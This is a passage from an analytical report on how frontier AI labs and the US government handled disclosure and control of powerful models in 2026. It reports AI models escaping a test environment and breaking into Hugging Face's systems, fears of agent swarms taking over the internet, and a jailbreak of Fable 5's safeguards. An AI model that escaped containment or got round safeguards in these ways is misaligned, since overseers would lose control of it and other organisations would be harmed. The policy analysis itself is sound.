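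The security firm AISLE raised a more specific objection, finding that free, openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, including some that were decades old. However, AISLE's researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models only the relevant code. Spencer Whitman, of the security firm Gray Swan, replied that the hard part is finding weak points among millions of lines of code and then confirming that an attack works. Mythos had done both by itself. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thought smaller models might match Mythos's results, but only with more skilled people and better tools.

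In April outsiders could check few of Anthropic's claims, because 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. The company released only cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had found. Other organizations soon provided evidence. The UK AI Security Institute called the model a "step up" over earlier ones and found that it could exploit poorly defended systems, a narrower finding than some headlines suggested. The partners' 10,000 flaws are stronger evidence, because many organizations found them in their own code.

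The sceptics were wrong to suspect that Anthropic had invented the danger. AISLE's test still suggests that other developers were not far behind.

### How close this came to decisive capability

Clark likewise told a conference in April that Mythos was ahead of its time but not a "special model". He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese developers to release downloadable models of this kind within another year to 18 months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, expected downloadable models to catch up at finding bugs in only about six months. OpenAI was reportedly already preparing a model that might match Mythos.

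A lead that rivals can close in months is not decisive. Anthropic's lead also shrank with every repair, because attackers can't use a flaw that everybody has fixed. A state that kept the model and its findings to itself might have had a decisive advantage in a short war, but not a lasting one.

Anthropic's short lead made it easier for the company to be open. It expected rivals to catch up, so it wanted defenders to prepare and lost little by telling the government what was coming. A lab that expected nobody to catch up would not have this reason to brief officials, and it would be revealing something far more valuable. Officials would also want more from it. In April they objected to 70 more users, partly to protect their own access, and they might well object to anyone else using a model that no competitor could match. The lab would also have reason to be more guarded. Anthropic let Google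 use Mythos Preview, which it would probably not have done if it had expected a permanent lead over Google.

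## The labs' public calls for government power over frontier AI

Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview but decided itself whether to release it. On June 10, 2026, nine weeks after the model was announced, Anthropic's chief executive called for a law that would let the government overrule such decisions. OpenAI also asked for binding rules in 2026, though in November 2025 it had argued that most AI needed very few. Both labs described rules they would accept if Congress imposed them on every large developer. They wrote much less about what they would do on their own before such a law existed.

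### OpenAI's move toward binding rules

In November 2025 OpenAI described two ways AI might develop. In the first, AI spreads like earlier technologies and ordinary policy can cope with it. OpenAI put the AI of the time in this category and said that most developers should face minimal new regulation, and certainly not different rules in each of the 50 states. In the second, superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt in the normal way. OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much then, so it expected to "probably" need the executive branch and foreign agencies, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It wanted accountability to public institutions in either case, but added that "how we get there might have to differ from the past".

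Under this plan, OpenAI would rely less on published rules and more on dealing directly with officials as AI came closer to decisive capability. That may be realistic, since Congress is slow. But a private arrangement with the White House is easier for a company to shape than a law, and OpenAI did not say what officials could require it to do.

By June 2026 the company had a more detailed proposal, its Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI, which calls for common testing, independent assessments, incident reports and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. The government would learn more about models under this scheme, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, points out that the evaluator could not block a deployment. It adds that most of what the scheme needs does not exist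 yet, and that policymakers, rather than OpenAI, would have to build much of it.

OpenAI's tone changed after the summer, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 9, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wanted the rules to apply only to the handful of labs building the most capable systems, and governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) appeared the same morning. The company also endorsed a federal measure that would require outside reviews of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

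In October OpenAI went a little further in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calling for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment, and for "government interventions that shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. It left the details of the interventions for a later paper.

Altman's remark that AGI might be better as a government project goes well beyond all this because it suggests a joint project or a transfer of control. Lehane's post proposes neither. An executive can speculate about nationalization without offering to give up control, so Altman's remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do.

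### Anthropic's proposal for a power to block

Anthropic made two calls in June. In the first, published on June 4, *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, as Scientific American reported. Anthropic said it expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and they would need to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it thought this would accomplish much less and would mainly change which lab was in front.

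Six days later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft, and he wanted the government to have a similar power over models that failed safety tests. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws because the risks were too uncertain to regulate precisely. Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview proved that AI models were now tools of "global and national strategic consequence".

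Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would test its models for four risks:

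- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could make the other three worse

The developer would publish the results and give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models. A government agency would then review the paperwork. If the developer had skipped a step or the assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

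Anthropic also listed ways to keep the agency from abusing this power, some of which would weaken the agency considerably. Under one option, the agency would have to win a lawsuit before it could impose anything, although a judge could expedite the case. Under another, it could act only on listed violations, not on its own judgment of the risk. Under this second option, an official who saw a danger that the independent evaluator had missed could not act on it. Anthropic presented these as options for lawmakers to combine and suggested that lawmakers might start with a lighter version. The essay therefore calls for more government power than the weakest version of the framework would create.

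The framework would also be slow to reveal a decisive capability inside a lab. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, which would have to cover any internal model substantially riskier than the ones on sale. If a model became decisive a week after one report, the next might be almost six months away. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 15 days, but Anthropic defines these as events such as theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk or a model deceiving its developer. A model that did what its owner wanted and gave the owner an overwhelming advantage would not count. The evaluator might notice such a model sooner. Anthropic would leave evaluators largely free to publish their concerns, except for confidential information and matters of national security, but a decisive model would very probably fall under the national security exception.

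Amodei wrote that the strongest systems could come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He preferred to start with present dangers and prepare to respond faster to later ones. His proposal is therefore least detailed about the stage at which a lab would have a decisive capability.

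### Fear of both companies and states

Amodei wants to limit the government's power because he thinks neither the government nor AI companies should hold the technology unchecked. In January he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios. He then named AI companies as the next tier of risk because they control large data centers, know best how to use their models and may be able to influence many millions of users. He admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of an AI company.

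His June essay describes how a democratic government might misuse AI. Human soldiers may refuse an unlawful order, but an automated drone army could obey it and let a government entrench itself. Anthropic had already lost government business over a similar argument with the Pentagon.

Private evaluators, courts and a short list of permitted grounds make sense as a response to both fears, because they would stop a reckless company without giving officials unlimited discretion. Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department made the kind of unexplained decision that Amodei wanted the law to prevent. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing what the Council on Foreign Relations called "undefined national security concerns".

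But such safeguards take time and require the lab to share information with several outside bodies. If a lab thought it was weeks from a decisive model, it would probably have to choose between keeping quiet and trusting officials bound by few of these safeguards.

### What the labs have promised to do without a law

The clearest promise is in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay he published in September. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

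1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. The second step would need government help because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Governments would have to take the third.

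Embedded evaluators could learn of a decisive model soon after the lab did, which would make it hard for executives to keep it secret. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but bank supervisors work for regulators, while his example of an evaluator was METR, a private research organization. Whether the government heard about a decisive model would depend on what the evaluators could report and to whom.

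OpenAI made promises of its own. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman supported Amodei's call to slow down and then wrote that the labs did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He said OpenAI now wrote a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before any training run that it expected to "significantly increase capability". Older safety frameworks had focused on releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that such documents cannot yet match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described more of the company's own precautions, including sandboxes to contain models during research and close monitoring of the models its staff use.

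OpenAI had already made one real sacrifice. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). No law required the pause, but it followed an embarrassing security failure, and OpenAI itself decided how long it would last.

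At the end of the year, Altman and Brockman proposed that all labs limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards work. The first test would be how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, notes that the proposal leaves open what the first threshold is and how a lab would pass. OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, much as Anthropic had argued in June.

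None of these commitments requires a lab to tell the government that a model appears to have decisive capability. Most of them also address dangers other than what the lab itself might do with the model. A safety case, for example, addresses whether a model might escape, deceive its makers or help a terrorist. A lab could pass every such test and still have a model that let it dominate its competitors. OpenAI's promise to stop work on systems it cannot safeguard would not apply to a model it could control.

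The labs might tell the government even though they haven't promised to. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview without any public commitment to do so. A promise would still be useful, because employees, investors and officials could hold the company to it when it was most tempted to stay silent.

The labs' staff have asked for something similar to what their leaders want. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signers said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Sutskever, who had once expected governments to fight over AGI, also signed. The statement made no demands of the signers' own employers.

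### What the calls have cost

A lab gives up little by asking for regulation if Congress is unlikely to pass it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Amodei's June proposals went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. A lab's actions on bills that might become law, and what it has given up, are better evidence of its sincerity.

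OpenAI's record on legislation is mixed. Lehane announced support for four California bills and acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. But all four had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature, so OpenAI had missed most of the time when its support could have helped. Two of the bills, on independent safety assessors and AI auditors, are relevant to oversight of frontier labs. The others cover chatbots for children and companies that make synthetic DNA. However, OpenAI says it supported the earlier frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as Anthropic did.

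The two companies differ more on whether federal law should override state law. Anthropic thinks Congress should override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and only for the specific functions those rules cover. It also says that following the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. This position goes against Anthropic's commercial interests, since a large AI developer would gain a lot from a single set of rules and protection from such lawsuits. OpenAI previously complained about a 50-state patchwork but has since moved toward Anthropic's position. Lehane now wants states to keep legislating until Congress acts, and to copy each other's laws so that Congress can eventually adopt them nationally.

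Amodei also wrote that Anthropic intended to provide "substantial financial backing" for its testing proposal and for a second one on job losses. A company's spending to promote rules that bind it is good evidence of sincerity, unless it expects the rules to hurt its competitors more.

The timing has made some people suspicious. As Nolan noted, Anthropic urged the option of a pause while preparing its share sale. It listed on Nasdaq on November 19, as a photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) shows. A warning about self-improving AI may attract investors by suggesting that the product is extraordinary, but Amodei was also asking for an agency that could forbid the company from selling its next model, which may deter them. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger. Anthropic had been making similar warnings for years,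 so the share sale probably did not cause them, though it may have affected when and how the company published them.

Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's training pause are more persuasive than any of either lab's essays. They show that a lab will sometimes sacrifice revenue or speed. But in both cases the lab kept control of the decision, so they are little evidence of whether a lab would give up control.

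### Moats, marketing and capture

Axios predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Critics who make the first charge usually argue that large companies welcome regulation because small ones cannot afford to comply, but that argument does not fit these proposals well. A startup would fall far below the revenue and spending thresholds Anthropic proposes, and Lehane also wants to exempt small developers. Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI, Google and a few others, can easily pay for evaluators.

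A coordinated slowdown is more open to the charge, because if every lab slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure companies that feared losing ground, but this might not reassure a lab that is already well behind.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made a sharper version of this argument in a thread that Willison (2026) quoted on June 10. Howard argued that if the leading lab really wants a slowdown, it should stop using its best model for frontier AI research and give everyone else access to it. He said Anthropic was doing the opposite, which increased its advantage. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, but he objected that the company's conduct did not match its words.

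His remedy would not work as he described it. Other labs could use the model to build a better one, so the frontier would still advance. General access to a model like Mythos would also help attackers. But he is right about internal use, because a power to block releases would hardly slow a lab that made its greatest gains by using a model privately. The lab might even find that power easier to accept for that reason. Amodei's September plan would address part of this criticism, since embedded evaluators would also see training and internal models.

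Regulatory capture is also a danger, because labs know far more about their models than regulators do and could end up steering the regulators. Anthropic anticipated this in its framework, which would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. The government might also rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, so that a lab could not pick the most lenient. These rules would help, but real independence will be difficult in a small field where people often move between labs and evaluators.

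The critics are probably right that self-interest shaped the proposals. A lab can believe in a danger and still favor the remedy that burdens it least. Both OpenAI and Anthropic prefer rules that bind every competitor, and both gave the same reason for not stopping alone. Their calls are decent evidence that they would obey a general law, even an expensive one, but much weaker evidence that a lab in the lead would give the government a power over itself that its competitors did not have to accept.

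### Whether people or AI should decide

Some people who build superintelligence may expect it to make better decisions than either the government or the labs. A public argument in November was about this possibility, which most debates about the government and the labs ignore.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also cited an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

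Leaders at other companies had been criticizing this outlook without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to keep agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

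Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He did not want AI to govern, but he thought more freedom for AI in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug would often save lives. In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

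The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit the distinction he drew. In February, for instance, he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which sounds more like medicine or driving than government. A 2024 passage fits less well. He imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans, though he offered this only as one possibility. The evidence about his staff is weaker, since it comes from unnamed people and an old slide, and Ball works for a competitor.

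The dispute matters because people who expected AI to govern well would have less reason to bring in the government. They might see officials as a temporary obstacle, or worry that a government would retrain the model for its own benefit. Even a few such people could influence the decision if they ran the team that first recognized a decisive capability.

In his denial, Amodei commits himself to democratic control but does not specify whom he would bring in. He has said he fears what governments could do with powerful AI, and the word "legitimate" would let him refuse an administration he thought was acting unlawfully. Wang and Altman were no more specific. A company can give people agency by selling them all a powerful assistant without giving their government any say over the underlying model.

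## When cooperation became compulsory: the summer of 2026

Two days after Amodei called for a law to block dangerous models, the Trump administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market without such a law. By the end of the month, it had also restricted OpenAI's newest model. Both companies had told officials what they were about to release.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had set up a voluntary system only ten days before the shutdown, when he signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the signing followed weeks of infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the order should be. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities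 and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A participating lab can ask whether a model still under development would be covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and it can choose those partners with officials. The order states that it does not create a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model.

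Officials could learn of a model early this way, since a lab can approach them before finishing it. But only cyber capabilities count toward the designation, so a model that doubled the speed of a lab's research would qualify only if it was also good at breaking into computers, which it probably would be. The 30 days are also counted back from a release, so they don't apply to a model that the lab keeps for its own use.

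### What officials knew before June 9

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters that passed risky requests on hacking or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to the partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the Mythos 5 release as a collaboration with the US government.

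Anthropic had already given the government notice of Fable's launch and access for testing, and had been in contact with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies since the spring. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company has not said how many of those hours were the US government's. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the June 9 date several times and that the government did not object (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

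It had also disclosed the safeguards' limits in the launch post. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, but the British institute had made progress toward one in a short test.

Even so, part of the government was alarmed. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report about the expansion of Project Glasswing. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was the telecom company whose alleged Chinese ties worried the White House. Other news accounts identified it as SK Telecom of South Korea, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

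So someone may have had an objection even though Anthropic heard none. A lab that briefs half a dozen agencies may hear nothing from the most worried one.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. That week Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call he had scheduled with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's best models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

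Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Another source told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never before indicated that it saw Fable as such a threat. The two sides may be describing different conversations, since officials could have raised the bypass in the morning without making clear how seriously they took it.

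In both accounts, the administration asked before it ordered, and Anthropic did not comply. The company argued that the bypass was minor and that other models on the market could produce the same results. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided everything that followed by fixing the problem or pausing access.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Amodei, at Trump's direction, to tell him that a letter was on its way. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called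 Lutnick back that night after realizing that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Lutnick had therefore used export law to recall a product. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a certain kind of export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike license applications, do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reported that no such review took place.

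The legal basis for Lutnick's letter is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, while his letter covered all foreigners. The rules do treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights, and the department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on enough of those answers, a danger Anthropic itself has often warned about. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, negotiated instead of suing.

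### The terms of the return

Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, while CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder with the technical background to go through the model's behavior line by line, took a larger role as the discussions became more detailed.

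On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Mayer Brown (2026). More than 100 companies and federal agencies got the model back this way. Fable stayed offline until July 1, when Anthropic restored it, a day after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists what the company committed to do for the government:

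- It will give designated officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and send them its threat reports before it publishes them.
- It will assign staff and a significant amount of computing power to joint research.
- It will work with the government and other labs on a shared voluntary standard.

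Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, partly an extension of work it was already doing, and not as a condition for getting its models back. The second fills an obvious gap, since officials had learned of the bypass from Amazon. The third is a small step toward a joint project. The first comes close to a promise to show the government any strategically important model, but it applies only before a broad release, so Anthropic could keep a decisive model for its own researchers without breaking it.

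The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A bypass that only got Fable to do what weaker models already do would score low on the first criterion.

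### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman discussed it at the White House in early June, before the directive against Anthropic. The White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy then asked the company to limit the release. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that models of that caliber were now handled this way. Lutnick spoke with Altman on June 24 to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

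Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected to need government approval for every customer. The company said the model fell short of the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

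According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI still objected publicly, writing that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It said it cooperated because this was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. GPT-5.6 did become widely available within weeks, on July 9.

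OpenAI's early previews were voluntary in the sense used here, because they began before anyone had threatened a lab with such an order. But its acceptance of the limits was not voluntary, because it came two weeks after the shutdown of Anthropic's models.

OpenAI lost 13 days of full sales, while Anthropic lost almost three weeks and had to cut off customers in the middle of their work. Axios reported that some of those customers rushed to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI may have lost less because it complied when officials asked, but it also had better relations with the White House, and its model was not yet on the market. Two cases are too few to tell which of these mattered most.

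### The framework that stayed secret

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the administration would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when it would take effect. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

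The next day officials discussed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), those present agreed to it, but the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get them early. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and said the country could not regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

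Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government soon produced 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In a letter dated October 30, it refused to release any part of the 30 records most relevant to the request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one of them is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, which broke the news in early November, adds that the government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

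The government cited the exemption for classified information as one of its grounds for withholding the seven pages. That is odd, because the White House official had talked in August as if the framework were unclassified.

Because of the secrecy, a lab that has not joined cannot know whether its next model would be covered, and outsiders cannot check whether a lab has told the government what it agreed to tell. The framework may even deal with models that a lab has no plans to release, but only the participants and the government would know.

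### Security or punishment

The administration had a reasonable security case. Anthropic had spent two months saying that models of this class were too dangerous for general use, and it had just released one to the public with filters as the main protection. If those filters failed, criminals and foreign spies would have a tool that could hack better than nearly any human. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

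The evidence about this particular bypass is much weaker. The report's most worrying finding was a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but independent cybersecurity specialists also wrote, in an open letter to the administration, that other leading models had the same problem. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the government's response was far out of line with its contents. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had led to the recall, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

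Some people therefore suspected another motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that, given the history between the two sides, it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. David Sacks had accused Anthropic the previous October of using fear to capture its regulators. In February the administration had blacklisted the company, which a federal judge later found was partly illegal retaliation. A source told Axios that officials resented the "lack of seriousness" with which Anthropic had treated the release.

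But officials probably did fear the model. An administration that only wanted to hurt Anthropic would hardly have restricted OpenAI within two weeks or given the models back so soon. Sacks wrote, in a post quoted by InfoQ (2026), that officials hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible". Officials' distrust of Anthropic explains why they chose a 90-minute deadline and a worldwide shutdown when a few days of talks might have been enough.

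### Licensing in practice

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the executive order had really set up an involuntary system of preapproval, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

Officials have said much the same. One told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the procedure in the order. The procedure is hardly voluntary if he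 threatens to use export controls on companies that skip it.

The system still lacks most of what makes a license useful to the company that gets one. A drug maker knows what to submit and who decides, and once it has approval it can sell the drug with some confidence. Anthropic had repeatedly told the government its release date, and the government did not object, but that protected the company for only three days. The government's legal position is also fragile, because a lab willing to stay offline during a lawsuit might well win, though few would want to try. Both Anthropic and OpenAI instead pressed the administration to set out a formal process for reviewing new models.

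### What other labs could learn from June

A lab might reasonably conclude from Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiences that it should tell the government less about a powerful model, or tell it later. Months of meetings and testing did not protect Anthropic from a sudden order, and its disclosure of the enlarged Glasswing list helped damage officials' trust. OpenAI also told the government early, and officials responded by choosing its first customers.

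Yet the immediate cause of the shutdown was a report from Amazon, not disclosure, and Anthropic then refused to act as quickly as officials wanted. A lab that had told the government nothing would have faced the same call from Amazon without friends in the Treasury or testers who knew its safeguards, and officials would have had good reason to suspect it was hiding something. Silence is now probably the worse choice for a lab that intends to sell its model, especially if it wants to list its shares. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the risk of the government switching off its models would have hung over Anthropic's offering.

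The same pressure makes later cooperation harder to interpret. In July Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. In 2025 that would have been a sign of willingness, but after June Google may only have been responding to the pressure.

The incentives are different for a model that never leaves the lab. Amazon could not have tested it, and no customer would complain about it. Officials have some power here, because Lutnick's letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology. The government's legal position would therefore be stronger against a lab's own researchers than it was against Fable's users. A single letter could stop many of the people working on an unreleased model. But Lutnick's letter named the two models it restricted, and officials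 would have to know that an unreleased model existed before they could write a similar letter about it.

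## What labs must tell governments about models they have not released

Officials might learn about an unreleased model because a lab's own policy or a law requires the lab to tell them, or because an employee goes to them without the company's consent. There was also an unplanned test of the labs' openness in 2026, when models under test broke into other organizations' systems and each company had to decide whom to tell.

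### The labs' own frameworks

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. Most of these precautions concern security and release, and few involve a government.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, and its highest level, Critical, calls for safeguards while a model is still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026, that a forthcoming model, Astra, was the first to reach that level in computer security. The company had said in August that this might happen, so the public heard about the capability before the model went on sale. This early disclosure is a good sign, although a company about to sell such a model has to explain its safeguards anyway.

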